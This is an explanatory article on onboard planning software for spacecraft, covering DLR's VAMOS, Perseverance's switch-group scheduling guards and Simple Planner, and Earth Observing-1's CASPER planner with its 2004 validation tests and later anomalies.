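The team planned to introduce VAMOS gradually. In a simulation mode, the software would only record what it had measured and what it would have decided. Operators would compare this log with other telemetry and check whether the ground planning system would have made the same decision. If the software proved reliable, they would let it act during limited campaigns. Routine use would begin only once the main users agreed that the mission benefited.

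BIROS reached orbit on 22 June 2016, but VAMOS never went into operation. DLR's *Mission Planning Technology*, a page about the control centre's planning software, attributes this to "spacecraft issues" and gives no details. It also does not say whether VAMOS ever ran in simulation mode.

*An Autonomous Mission Controller for Earth Observing Satellites* (Pralet, Lesire and Jaubert, 2019) lists VAMOS among systems already deployed in space, but its only source is the 2013 design paper, which appeared three years before the launch. DLR's own account gives a different impression and is more reliable, because DLR operated the satellite.

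BIROS did run other autonomous software. According to eoPortal, in late 2016 it used a camera to approach a small satellite it had released earlier, closing from 3 kilometres to 30 metres in two days. Whatever stopped VAMOS therefore did not prevent all experiments with autonomy on the satellite. *Attitude Control on TET-1 and BIROS* (Hoffmann, Terzibaschian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the FireBird mission ended in December 2020. Payload operations had ended, but BIROS remained available for operational experiments and training.

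Wille, Wörle and Lenzen (2013), in *VAMOS*, expected the experiment to verify the gain from moving some planning to the spacecraft. The planning group's list of its own papers, DLR's *Publications*, includes three about VAMOS from 2013 and 2014, but no later title reports flight results. VAMOS is therefore evidence only about the design. The threshold rule can be checked on paper, but there are no published flight figures for how many extra images it would have allowed or how often a late event would have upset the priorities.

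DLR now plans to validate the concept by testing OBETTE in SeRANIS, a project led by the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The project's satellite, ATHENE-1, went into orbit on 1 October 2026 with 15 experiments, according to the press release *Ein Experimentallabor im Erdorbit* (2026). The control centre will use the satellite to test new ways of automating operations, according to DLR's *Satellit ATHENE-1* (2026).

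## Simulated Mars days with larger and smaller versions of an activity

Like VAMOS, Perseverance's switch groups have no flight results, because the mission left them off. The evidence of how well they work comes from simulations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers were developing the rover's planner. Agrawal and colleagues reported the experiments in 2019 and published a journal version in 2021.

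### How the scheduler builds a plan

The scheduler begins with a plan in which the rover sleeps for the whole sol while its battery charges. It then takes the activities one at a time, in order of priority. For each activity, it removes the permitted start times that conflict with activities already placed, for example because both need the same device. It works out how much heating the activity needs and when the rover must be awake, and it rejects any start time that would drain the battery too far. It then picks the remaining time closest to the team's preferred time, or the earliest if the team has no preference.

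Each activity placed in the plan takes time away from sleep and lowers the projected battery charge. The charge must stay above one minimum throughout the sol and meet a second minimum at handover, when the next plan begins. It must also stay below a maximum, because charging beyond that level harms the battery in the long run. The rover may have to stay awake to keep the charge below this maximum.

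The scheduler doesn't look ahead or move an activity it has already placed within a run, so a poor early placement can block a later activity, and the result depends heavily on the order of priority. Gaines mentions a ground tool that looks for the best order, and Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype that simulates many possible versions of a sol to find it.

When the scheduler runs again later in the sol, it starts from the current time and battery charge and can place the remaining activities differently.

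### What rescheduling recovers without alternatives

In *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover*, Chi, Chien and colleagues (2018) studied how a rover could finish earlier by rescheduling activities that had no alternative versions. So that the rover could keep working while the scheduler computed a new schedule, they used a commit window, a short period in which activities go ahead under the old schedule and the new run cannot move them. They considered running the scheduler at fixed intervals, after events such as an early finish, or both.

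They also studied flexible execution, in which the rover can adjust start times without waiting for a new schedule. If thirty activities end early in a sol and the rover waits 30 seconds each time for the scheduler, it loses 15 minutes, most of which flexible execution could save. Gaines (2025) describes the version on Perseverance in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*. A separate program runs about once a second and can start the next activity early or delay it. The scheduler runs again only after a significant deviation, such as a failed activity or one that ends much earlier than planned. *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty* (2021), published after the original study, discusses how the research influenced the flight software.

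To simulate durations, Chi and colleagues compared predicted and actual times from Curiosity and built a model in which activities end 32 percent early on average. If a plan contains six hours of activities scheduled one after another, they finish 1 hour 55 minutes early on average. Rescheduling can recover at most that much time, and in practice it recovers less.

Even an ideal scheduler that took no time to run could not recover all the time saved when activities ended early. On one kind of sol, the next activity needed a preheat and could not start any sooner. On sols with a long drive, some activities ran in parallel, so finishing one of them early did not make the plan end sooner. On sols with a medium drive, the drive could not start before its permitted window opened. The share of time that can be recovered therefore depends on the plan's structure as well as on how early activities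 end.

A switch group would let the rover spend some of the recovered time on science, though perhaps only a small part. Extending a mosaic from 100 to 400 seconds would use five of the 50 minutes the rover gained in the short-morning example.

### How the largest mosaic pushes out later work

Take a simplified plan with three mandatory pieces of work, listed in order of priority:

- a drive that starts at 0 seconds and should take 600 seconds
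- a mosaic of 100, 200 or 400 seconds, which can start once the drive is over
- a spectrometer reading of 200 seconds, which must start between 700 and 900 seconds and cannot overlap the mosaic

If the drive takes as long as planned, the three versions of the mosaic have the following effects.

| Mosaic | Mosaic runs | Reading runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 600–700 | 700–900 |
| 200 seconds | 600–800 | 800–1,000 |
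| 400 seconds | 600–1,000 | no permitted start time left |

The scheduler tries the 400-second mosaic first and accepts it, because it has not yet placed the reading. By the time it reaches the reading, there is no room left, and it cannot go back and shrink the mosaic. The 200-second version would have been the right choice. If the drive had ended at 500 seconds or earlier, the largest version would have fitted too.

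Agrawal and colleagues give two reasons against the obvious remedy of placing the switch group last, once all the other mandatory work has a slot. The scheduler leaves fewer gaps if it fills the sol roughly from beginning to end. Other activities may also depend on the mosaic, and they are hard to place until its end time is known.

### Reserving time

The first two remedies use guards. A guard is a resource check, computed before execution, that allows a larger option only if enough is left for the mandatory activities. On the ground, software builds a nominal schedule in which every activity takes its predicted time and the switch group contains only its smallest version. It notes when the smallest version ends. During the sol, a larger version may run only if it ends by the same time:

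$$t_{\text{latest}}=T_{\text{nominal}}-d_i$$

Here *T*<sub>nominal</sub> is the time the smallest version ends in the nominal schedule, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the duration of the larger version, and *t*<sub>latest</sub> is its latest permitted start.

In the example, the smallest mosaic ends at 700 seconds, so the 200-second version must start by 500 seconds and the 400-second version by 300. This ensures that the reading can start at 700 seconds as planned. But the reading could wait until 900 seconds, and the guard doesn't account for this possible delay. As a result, it rejects the 200-second mosaic when the drive ends on time, even though there is room for it.

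When they built the nominal schedule, Agrawal and colleagues tried to loosen the guard by placing the smallest version as late as its own window allowed. A later *T*<sub>nominal</sub> gives the larger versions more room. The table shows how the effect in the example depends on the latest time the smallest mosaic may start, with all times in seconds.

| Mosaic | Latest start, original guard | Loosened guard, smallest mosaic placed at 800 | Loosened guard, smallest mosaic placed at 850 | Latest start that leaves room for the reading |
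|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | 500 | 700 | 750 | 700 |
| 400 seconds | 300 | 500 | 550 | 500 |

The loosened guard happens to be exactly right with the smallest mosaic at 800 seconds, but it is unsafe at 850. In that case, if the drive ends at 550 seconds, the guard permits the 400-second mosaic, which ends at 950 and leaves no permitted start time for the reading. The method works only if the mosaic's window happens to suit the activities that follow.

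The original guard allows the larger version only if earlier activities have saved at least as much time as it adds. In the simulations, activities took 90 percent of their planned time on average. At that rate, a rover would need 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) of earlier planned work to save the 300 seconds that the largest mosaic adds. If activities ended about 30 percent early, as Agrawal and colleagues say they did on Curiosity, 1,000 seconds would be enough.

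Finishing the drive early also doesn't help a larger mosaic pass the original guard if the mosaic cannot start earlier. If the light is right only from 600 seconds onwards, for example, neither larger version can end by 700, however early the drive ends. The guard would reject both on every sol, even if the rover had nothing else to do for the next hour.

### Reserving energy

The two guards treat time the same way but protect the battery differently. For the Fixed Point guard, the ground records the charge projected for the moment when the smallest version ends in the nominal schedule. A larger version may run only if the charge at that moment would be at least as high.

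The guard can wrongly reject the larger mosaic when the whole plan runs early. Suppose the nominal schedule leaves 60 units of charge when the smallest mosaic ends at noon, and a measurement that needs 5 units follows. During the sol, earlier activities save 4 units, and the larger mosaic would need 2 units more than the smallest. Because the plan is running early, the measurement would also be over by noon, leaving 60 + 4 − 2 − 5 = 57 units. The guard rejects the larger mosaic because 57 is less than the 60 units in the nominal schedule at noon. But the nominal schedule would have left only 55 units after the measurement, so the rover would have had 2 units more than planned at that point in the plan.

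A second Fixed Point check protects the charge at handover. The ground calculates how much energy the nominal schedule leaves above the handover minimum, and the extra energy for a larger version must not exceed it:

$$d_i e_i-d_1 e_1\le E_{\text{left}}$$

The *d* terms are durations and the *e* terms are rates of energy use, where 1 stands for the smallest version and *i* for the larger one. *E*<sub>left</sub> is the energy left over. The formula in the 2019 paper has the inequality sign reversed, but the explanation beside it is clear. If taking a mosaic uses 90 watts, extending it from 100 to 200 seconds needs 2.5 more watt-hours, and extending it from 100 to 400 seconds needs 7.5 more. With 5 watt-hours left over, the scheduler could choose the middle version but not the largest.

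The Sol Wide guard keeps account of energy over the whole plan. The ground projects the energy level once the scheduler has placed everything up to and including the smallest version (*E*<sub>1</sub>), and again once it has placed all the activities (*E*<sub>2</sub>). The difference is the energy that the remaining mandatory activities need. After placing a larger version, the scheduler must still have

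$$E\ge E_{\text{handover}}+(E_1-E_2)$$

Suppose *E*<sub>1</sub> is 70 units, *E*<sub>2</sub> is 52 and the handover minimum is 40. The remaining activities need 18 units, so at least 58 must be left after the scheduler places the larger version. A version that needs 15 units more than the smallest would leave 55, so the scheduler rejects it unless earlier activities have saved at least 3 units. The scheduler checks this each time it tries to place the larger version, so the guard still works when the plan runs early.

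The ground calculation ignores the battery's maximum charge so that it also counts energy the battery could not store. The rover still enforces the maximum during the sol.

Energy can dip below the minimum earlier in the sol even if there is enough at handover. To reduce this risk, ground software simulates the plan many times with random durations. If a mandatory activity fails to run after a larger version has run, the software raises the guard by a fixed amount. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed steps may make the guard too strict and suggest searching for a more exact value. Even an exact value would depend on which cases were simulated.

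### Running the scheduler again

The third remedy, which needs no guards, is to plan with the smallest version until shortly before the activity is due and then run the scheduler again with the largest. If the new schedule contains all the mandatory activities, the rover keeps it. Otherwise the scheduler tries the next largest version, and returns to the smallest if no larger one fits. Each run allows the remaining activities their full predicted time, so the method relies only on time the rover has already saved.

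If the drive in the example ends on time, the first run, with the 400-second mosaic, fails to schedule the reading, but the second, with the 200-second mosaic, succeeds. The time guard would have limited the mosaic to 100 seconds.

Agrawal and colleagues tested starting the scheduler's runs either 15 minutes before the smallest version of an activity was due or when the activity before it ended. Waiting for the previous activity to end gives the scheduler the latest information about time and energy, but leaves less time to compute. The smallest version may then enter the commit window before the runs finish, after which the scheduler cannot replace it.

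They also tested two responses to this problem. The scheduler can accept the smallest version and stop looking for a larger one, or it can withdraw the smallest version from the schedule and carry on. If it withdraws the smallest version, it may find no room for any version in the next run.

The extra computation appears manageable for a single switch group. Gaines counted more than 6,500 scheduling cycles in the planner's first year of routine use, averaging 6 seconds each. Three runs would take about 18 seconds at that average, or 90 seconds if each run took 30 seconds.

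### What happened in the simulated sols

Agrawal and colleagues started from eight kinds of sol (Martian day), which were the best available forecasts of Perseverance's work at the time. Each had 20 to 40 activities. They made ten variants of each kind by adding one switch group, a set of three versions of an activity in which the second lasted twice as long as the first and the third four times as long. They simulated each of the 80 variants 20 times with random durations, for a total of 1,600 sols per method, and repeated the comparison with different starting charges.

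Each mandatory activity earned one point, as did whichever version of the switch group ran. The middle version earned an extra half point and the largest an extra full point. Agrawal and colleagues gave mandatory activities far more weight, and they compared the extra points only for methods that dropped no mandatory activity. To get an upper bound, they used a scheduler that was given every activity's actual duration in advance.

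| Method | Mandatory activities dropped per sol | Score for larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the largest version | about 0.25 | not compared |
| Always the middle version | about 0.07 | not compared |
| Sol Wide, loosened time guard | about 0.1 | not compared |
| Fixed Point, loosened time guard | about 0.04 | not compared |
| Repeated runs, withdrawing a committed version | some | not compared |
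| Fixed Point, original time guard | none | much lower than the best two |
| Repeated runs when the group is next, accepting a committed version | none | lower than when starting 15 minutes ahead |
| Sol Wide, original time guard | none | among the two closest to the upper bound |
| Repeated runs from 15 minutes ahead, accepting a committed version | none | among the two closest to the upper bound |

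Always choosing the largest version lost one mandatory activity every four sols on average, and always choosing the middle one lost one every 14. Agrawal and colleagues compare this with a study of Curiosity that found about one lost activity in 90 sols, so neither rule is acceptable. But losing one activity every four sols also means that the largest version caused no loss in at least three quarters of the sols. A planner that always chose the smallest version would have given up many larger observations unnecessarily.

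The loosened time guard did more damage with Sol Wide than with Fixed Point, probably because Fixed Point rejected more of the larger versions on energy grounds, including some that would have taken time from other work. Similarly, a fuller battery at the start sometimes made matters worse because the scheduler could then choose a larger version for which there was enough energy but not enough time.

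Fixed Point also scored lower once the starting charge rose above 80 percent of the maximum. A battery near its limit cannot store the energy saved by finishing an activity early. If the rover then tries a larger version, its charge can fall below the fixed guard value even though earlier work used less energy than planned. The BIROS thresholds have a related weakness when a battery is full.

Sol Wide and the better form of repeated runs did about equally well. Sol Wide needs a nominal schedule and a set of simulations on the ground before the plan goes to the rover, but only a comparison on board. Repeated runs need no such preparation but use more of the rover's computing time. Sol Wide would therefore have an advantage on a spacecraft that has a slower processor or runs the scheduler less often, while repeated runs are more attractive if the ground team is short of time.

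### How far the results carry over

Agrawal and colleagues drew activity durations from a normal distribution with a mean of 90 percent of the planned time, set so that 10 percent would overrun. They cut every overrun back to the planned duration, because a late activity can push out another one whichever version the scheduler chose. This made the effect of the switch group easier to see, but it removed the cases where a reserve is most likely to be too small.

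The cut affected most of the simulated sols. If each activity independently has a 10 percent chance of overrunning, a sol with 20 activities has an 88 percent chance of at least one overrun, and a sol with 40 has a chance of over 98 percent. Most of these overruns would have been short, about 4 percent of the planned duration on average, though real drives can overrun by much more.

The successful methods all reserve enough for the remaining activities to take their full planned time, and no activity in the simulation could take longer. Zero losses therefore show that the reserves are large enough under the assumptions behind them, but are little evidence of what would happen on a sol when the reading after the mosaic takes five minutes longer than planned. Such an overrun would disrupt a fixed plan too, but a larger mosaic may already have used the spare time that would have absorbed it.

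The assumed margins may have led the planner to choose the larger versions less often. Agrawal and colleagues used a margin of 10 percent, well below Curiosity's 30 percent, because the mission team they were modeling wanted to plan with less margin. If operators kept margins as large as Curiosity's, more time would become free during the sol, and the planner could choose larger versions more often. A team that trims its margins gains less from a switch group because it has already planned activities for some of the spare time.

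None of the guards reserves data volume, which the researchers expected to be less of a constraint than time or energy. But the largest mosaic, at 4×4 pictures, produces about four times as much data as a 1×4 mosaic. Perseverance's scheduler checks data volume when it places an activity, but on a sol with a tight data limit, a large mosaic could pass the time and energy guards and still leave too little data volume for a later mandatory activity. Repeated runs would catch this if the scheduler applied its data check to the whole plan.

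The 2019 experiments also used only one switch group per plan, although the mission team wanted several. The time guard extends easily to several groups because each larger version has to end by the time its own smallest version would have ended. Energy is harder to handle because all the groups draw on the same surplus. For the Fixed Point handover check, Agrawal and colleagues propose a running balance, from which the scheduler subtracts the extra energy each time it chooses a larger version. The scheduler would then give energy to the highest-priority group first, even if two smaller upgrades in other groups were worth more to the scientists.

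The number of combinations grows quickly as groups are added. Four groups of three versions give 81 combinations. The repeated-run method would leave most of them untried, because it runs the scheduler at most once for each version in each group, or 12 times. At 6 seconds a run, that takes at most 72 seconds, while trying all 81 would take about eight minutes.

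## Observation requests in flight on Earth Observing-1

On Earth Observing-1, operators on the ground approved goals, or observation requests, instead of versions of an activity, and the planner ran in orbit for years. NASA launched the satellite in November 2000 to test new cameras. From January 2004 it also ran the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that could take an image, search it for an event such as fresh lava, and schedule another image in response. The onboard planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), worked out the steps for each goal.

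Before the experiment, people on the ground made these decisions, and the process was slow. *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, describes a weekly meeting to choose scenes and a daily upload of commands. Ground stations often delivered the image data on tape, which could take several days. If scientists then found a forest fire in an image and wanted another, they had to request it at the next weekly meeting.

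### From one picture of Etna to the next

Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, use the volcano Etna in Sicily as their typical case:

1. The ground sends a list of targets, including Etna, as goals.
2. CASPER builds a plan for imaging them.
3. The satellite photographs Etna with Hyperion, a camera that records 220 narrow bands of visible and infrared light.
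4. Onboard software reads part of the image back from the recorder and searches it for hot pixels.
5. If it finds fresh lava or an active vent, it raises a new observation request for Etna.
6. CASPER repairs the plan to fit the request.
7. The execution software, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), expands the plan into commands, and the cycle starts again.

If the software finds no activity, the satellite does not send the image to Earth. NASA's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the official account of the experiment, describes a variant in which the software then requests the target with the next highest priority on the list.

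The satellite's processor was too slow to analyse all 220 bands, so the detectors used 12. Six were for finding clouds, and the other six varied with the event. Most detectors compared the brightness of each pixel with fixed thresholds and then counted pixels. The volcano detector compared the number of hot pixels with the number in an earlier image, and the ice detector calculated what share of the ice and water pixels were ice. These rules were simple, and in ground tests clouds or heavy smoke could make the flood detector fail.

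### What the ground had fixed

In the Etna example, scientists rather than the satellite decided where to look next. They chose a target, a detector and a follow-up scene, and the ground had to upload the follow-up scene before the detector ran.

| | Fixed on the ground | Worked out in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | targets and follow-up scenes, with their priorities | whether to take the follow-up, and what to drop if observations conflict |
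| Timing | when the satellite passes over each target | when to carry out the steps before and after each image |
| Pointing | angles and wheel speeds for each target | when to turn |
| Camera | imaging mode | when to switch on power, open covers and take calibration images |
| Detection | the detector and its thresholds | the result for each image |

The team also checked beforehand whether the follow-up would fit into the weekly schedule. If it would not, they kept the first image but left out the detector. CASPER therefore usually received requests that the team already expected to fit.

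The satellite turned by changing the speed of spinning wheels, and the settings for each turn depended on where it was pointing and how fast the wheels were already spinning. Rabideau and colleagues avoided recalculating the settings in orbit by having the satellite point straight down again and reset its wheels after each scene. For ten targets, the ground team then needed settings for ten turns out and ten turns back, instead of 90 turns between targets. CASPER could reorder the scenes without making the settings wrong, but the satellite made some unnecessary turns.

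According to NASA, a flood detection could lead to requests for images of neighbouring areas on later orbits, to find how far the water extended. The satellite could choose only follow-up scenes that the ground had already uploaded, so it had less freedom than some descriptions of the system suggest.

Other requests came from a network of satellites and ground sensors. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* that software on the ground matched reports of eruptions, floods or fires with campaigns that scientists had defined. The software then generated an observation request, which a ground planner scheduled. CASPER could still reject the request if the satellite lacked the resources. People approved the kinds of event to image, but did not have to approve each place. The two papers that count these observations give different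 totals, over 700 in this paper and over 500 in a later one.

The system combined several forms of approval. For an ordinary observation, the ground approved a goal and CASPER worked out the steps. A follow-up was closer to a prepared branch, since the ground had fixed both the condition that triggered it and the new target. The sensor network used a rule, but applied it on the ground.

### How CASPER repaired a plan

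An observation consisted of more than 78 smaller activities, and a week contained about 100 observations. Planning the whole week in detail would have taken about 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had 32, so it kept a rough plan for the week and filled in the details about six hours ahead.

CASPER used iterative repair to fit a new request into the plan. It added the request even if this broke a constraint, then removed the conflicts one at a time. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, gives the example of a conflict in which the recorder doesn't have enough space.

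Rabideau and colleagues say the recorder can hold about nine images. Suppose it already has seven, the plan includes two more before the next downlink, and the lava detector requests another. CASPER finds that the tenth image will not fit. It can add an activity that frees memory, remove an observation or move one. To move one, it chooses an observation and a new start time, then checks the plan again. If the move causes another conflict, for example with a ground contact, CASPER repairs that too. The satellite must also pass over the target at the new time, so CASPER can't simply move an image to the next free hour.

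CASPER could move or remove observations until it had committed them for execution, whereas Perseverance's planner leaves an activity where it has placed it. To make the software smaller, Tran and colleagues removed the parts that optimised schedules and that could go back and try a different series of choices. The flight version looked for a plan without conflicts rather than the best plan, and building one took tens of minutes.

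The routine data sent to Earth recorded each repair CASPER made, but not the alternatives it had considered. Those were in separate log files, which operators had to request. The team could replay the repairs on the ground if it could recreate CASPER's starting state.

### Checks between the plan and the satellite

SCL checked each command against the satellite's current state before passing it to the original flight software, which carried it out and had its own fault protection. For example, the Hyperion camera could overheat if it stayed on too long. Operators checked that each command to switch it on had a matching command to switch it off, and CASPER's model limited the time between them. SCL and the fault protection each switched the camera off if it stayed on too long. The experiment also ran on the recorder's processor, separate from the main computer.

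Some readings reached SCL too slowly for it to check every command in time, so the team left out several checks on time-critical commands.

A test on 1 April 2004 shows how the layers worked together. The satellite photographed sea ice at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and the software extracted the bands it needed. A timing bug caused SCL to record this step as a failure, although it had worked. CASPER had already committed to the first analysis, due immediately afterwards, and could no longer withdraw it. SCL blocked that analysis because the step before it had apparently failed. CASPER had time to remove a second analysis, due an hour later, from the plan. The satellite was safe throughout, but it lost the follow-up because of the false failure record.

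### The tests of 2004

NASA required the software to succeed five times at each of four tasks:

- take an image within two weeks of a request
- send data to Earth within a week of a request
- keep or discard data according to an onboard analysis
- take a follow-up image chosen by an onboard analysis, at least once within 48 hours of the first image

The first two tasks went quickly. Five tests between 8 and 29 January 2004 covered both.

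The first successful retargeting came on 17 March. The team normally designed such a test about a week ahead, rehearsed it on a copy of the flight computer, and uploaded the goals a few hours before the first image. The first target was the Great Sand Dunes in Colorado. CASPER planned the wheel preparation, the turn and the image, and SCL issued the commands. The software then extracted the bands it needed and ran the cloud detector. Based on the result, the satellite changed its target to Port-au-Prince in Haiti. The test plan included both places and the list of steps for the second image. NASA's flight log doesn't record how cloudy the dunes were or how much time passed between the two images.

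The log lists eight attempts at retargeting.

| Date in 2004 | First target | Prepared follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Great Sand Dunes | Port-au-Prince | successful |
| 25 March | Lake Mendota, for ice | Great Sand Dunes | unsuccessful, image completely cloudy |
| 1 April | Prudhoe Bay, for sea ice | Barrow Lake | failed, timing bug |
| 7 April | Stromboli volcano at night | Stromboli at night or Kokee | failed, processor reset |
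| 29 April | Resolute Bay, for sea ice | Ward Hunt Ice Shelf | successful |
| 7 May | Erebus volcano at night | Erebus or Stromboli at night | successful |
| 12 May | Lake Monona, for flooding | Lake Monona | successful |
| 14 May | Erebus at night | Erebus by day | successful |

NASA declared the technology fully validated after the last of these. A summary in the same report counts 25 March as a success and leaves out 14 May. The log is more believable because it gives the reason for the failure. It also lists a detector marked "force retarget" for 29 April, so the team may have arranged that change of target whatever the image showed. Even if all five successes count, they show that the satellite could complete the cycle but are weak evidence of how well it recognised events.

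The tests of discarding data were also modest. On 25 March the software marked the completely cloudy picture of Lake Mendota for deletion because it found no hot spots. In the cloud tests, the team replaced the deletion with a dummy activity so that it could retrieve the image and check the decision.

### Three years of routine use

By January 2005 the software was running the satellite's operations full time, at a lower cost than before. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, gives the totals up to 2007. The counts below exclude the tests.

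| Counted up to | Autonomous observations | Runs with onboard analysis and retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | over 2,700 | over 300 |
| 2006 | over 4,000 | over 400 |
| 2007 | over 11,000 | over 1,500 |

The satellite thus made about one retargeting run for every seven to ten observations. Fewer detections may have changed the plan, because a run could count as a retargeting even if the detector found nothing. In NASA's retargeting tests, the satellite photographed the same place again if the analysis justified it and a different place if not. NASA does not separate the two outcomes in its total of 300.

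For volcanoes, ice and floods together, the satellite collected 97,350 megabytes of data, and the software reduced the amount sent to Earth to 837 megabytes. This was a reduction by a factor of 116, and the goal had been a factor of 10. A volcanic hot spot typically covers 5 to 30 pixels of an image with about 262,000, so the satellite can send those pixels and their positions and omit the rest. NASA describes the result as a hundredfold increase in science return, which Sherwood and colleagues define as the number of events captured per megabyte sent to Earth. By that measure, sending a hundredth of the data raises science return a hundredfold even if the satellite captures the same events as before. The figure also leaves out events that the detectors missed.

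NASA also claims that replacing cloudy images could double the number of usable ones, because clouds cover more than half the surface in the middle latitudes, but this is true only if the satellite can take enough extra images. If it can send 100 images to Earth and half of all images are cloudy, it has to take 200 to send 100 clear ones. Rabideau and colleagues write that the satellite could take only one or two images per orbit. If it is already taking as many as it can, discarding the cloudy ones saves memory and transmission time but yields no more clear images, unless the satellite has information about the clouds before it takes an image.

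Response times are harder to establish because the flight log includes no elapsed times. NASA says the software cut the reaction to an event from several days to several hours, but the orbit limits how soon the satellite can photograph the same place again. Sherwood and colleagues count five passes over a target in 16 days at latitudes up to 45 degrees, and up to 16 near the poles, so the next chance to photograph Etna comes about three days later on average. Chien and colleagues count five passes by day and another five by night, which would halve the wait if a night image is good enough. A reaction within hours is more plausible when the follow-up image is of a different place that the satellite is about to pass.

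### Mistakes in the model

In the 22 months up to July 2005, the team recorded about 25 anomalies, and four of them resulted in lost images. The most common cause of the anomalies was an error in the software's model of the satellite.

The worst loss came on 21 February 2005. Two observations overlapped, and CASPER's attempt to resolve the conflict put the satellite into an abnormal state. CASPER then deleted every later observation because each conflicted with that state. Operators noticed only when the expected images failed to arrive, and by then the satellite had lost 11 scenes. CASPER had used a permitted repair each time. The safety checks protected the satellite, but nothing guaranteed a minimum number of observations in the plan.

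In a similar conflict in June 2005, CASPER scheduled the opening of the camera covers without the matching step to close them, and it again began to delete later scenes. This time, SCL detected the open covers and closed them before the satellite turned to face the Earth. That returned the satellite to a normal state, so later scenes fit into the schedule again.

Model errors could also block useful work. In July 2004 SCL blocked a downlink because the transmitter's current and voltage were not at their operating levels, which they could reach only once the transmitter was on. Operators started the downlink manually. No data were lost, because SCL had also prevented the images from being erased before they reached the ground.

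### How much came from deciding in orbit

NASA never flew the same targets with a fixed plan, or with a planner that could choose its own follow-ups, so nobody can calculate from this record how adaptive the system was. The reduction in data measures how much smaller the short summaries were than the full images they came from. A fixed plan could have included the same summaries without changing a target.

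The gain from choosing a follow-up depends on how often the first image shows an event. Suppose 20 of 100 volcano images show fresh lava. A fixed plan that photographs every volcano twice takes 100 extra images to get 20 useful follow-ups. With a reliable detector, the satellite takes only those 20 and can use the other 80 opportunities elsewhere. If 90 of the images show fresh lava, only 10 opportunities are freed. The published totals do not include the proportion of first images that showed an event.

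Ground planning could also adapt the satellite's observations. On 20 and 25 February 2004, before the first onboard retargeting, a ground planner successfully used cloud forecasts from a weather satellite to choose between lake targets. This method avoids taking a cloudy picture in the first place. If three days pass before the satellite sees the same volcano again, a quick ground team could often make the retargeting decision in time. Some of the advantage of onboard detection came from replacing an unusually slow ground process.

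After a detection, the scientists wanted the satellite to photograph the target on its next five passes, to run the detector again each time, or to continue until the event was over. The team found such campaigns difficult to specify because each follow-up scene had to be in the upload. Predictions of the satellite's position two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, and a scene usually lasted only eight seconds. Later scenes could also conflict with ground contacts, which people booked without knowing what the satellite would detect.

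A planner allowed to photograph anything would have faced the same difficulties, because it relied on the ground's table of passes and pointing angles. Rabideau and colleagues judged the onboard position data accurate enough for predictions one day ahead. If engineers had moved the ground's orbit software onto the satellite, it could have updated its own pointing data. That software ran in Matlab, and adapting it to the flight processor would have taken additional work.

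## Which choices Perseverance's planner was given in operation

Perseverance's planner decides when activities run and whether to include optional ones. It doesn't choose what an activity contains, and unlike the planner on Earth Observing-1, it doesn't work out the steps of an observation. Simple Planner is the mission's name for the planner on the rover together with the software that people on the ground use to prepare its plans. The system has run the rover since 5 October 2023, except during software updates, recovery from safe mode and periods when the Sun blocks contact with Mars.

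### What the ground sends and what the rover decides

The ground team now sends Perseverance an onboard plan file instead of the master sequence it used to send. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) shows the same day's work in both forms.

| | Master sequence | Onboard plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 11:42:03 | planner decides |
| Start of heating | 11:50:42 | planner decides |
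| Remote science | 11:54:30 | between 11:30 and 13:30, with mast and camera warm |
| Drive | 13:12:34 | after the remote science, with motors warm and no radio contact with an orbiter |
| Images after the drive | 15:19:50 | after the drive, and not alongside remote science |
| Shutdown | 15:59:12 | planner decides |

The remote science should take 53 minutes. If it starts at 11:54:30 and takes exactly that long, a rover following the master sequence waits 25 minutes before it drives. A rover using the plan file can start driving at about 12:47 if the motors are warm.

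For each activity, the plan file also gives a priority, the expected power use, the devices it needs and the command sequence that carries it out. The team can make one activity depend on another having started, finished or succeeded. It can also "pin" an activity to a single start time, so the planner cannot choose when to schedule it. The team sets the minimum battery charges for the sol and for handover.

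Within these limits, the planner decides when to sleep, when to heat each device and when to start each activity. It drops an activity that cannot start before its window closes. Gaines explains that the planner starts sequences written by people rather than performing activities itself, and that it can't control when radio contacts occur. In the first year, it handled more than 22,000 activities, of which the team had requested more than 7,000. The rest were presumably mostly heating and other supporting work.

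The planner considers only a limited number of activities at once, to keep each scheduling run short. The others wait in a list called the hopper and move up as places become free. Until an activity moves up, it cannot use spare time, even if it would fit.

The ground software also affects how much freedom the planner has. When the rover will run several activities as a unit, the software has to combine their time windows. At first it kept only the times that suited every activity. If one could run from 10:00 to 12:00 and another from 11:30 to 13:00, only the half hour from 11:30 to 12:00 remained. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, recall that this rule felt draconian. The science and instrument teams accepted a looser rule that should still respect their wishes 99 percent of the time.

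Some hardware tolerates little flexibility. Turning a sample handling arm heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, so the team forces the rover to stay awake through several activities in a row. SHERLOC has a narrow range between its minimum and maximum temperatures and does not work well with flexible heating. Even so, Gaines reports better SHERLOC measurements under the planner, because the planner heats the instrument more efficiently.

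The team also rules out plans that would let the planner change a sol's main purpose, because it doesn't have time to prepare that much alternative work each day. Hazelrig and colleagues give the example of planning a drive and learning the next day that the rover had drilled instead. The rule excludes the kind of branch that Bresina and colleagues found valuable, in which a rover abandons its target and looks for other rocks. Perseverance's planner can still skip or move parts of a day's work.

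### From a fixed order to a flexible one

The mission introduced the planner in two stages. In the first, activities could take more or less time than planned and start earlier or later, but they stayed in the same order (Waldram 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*).

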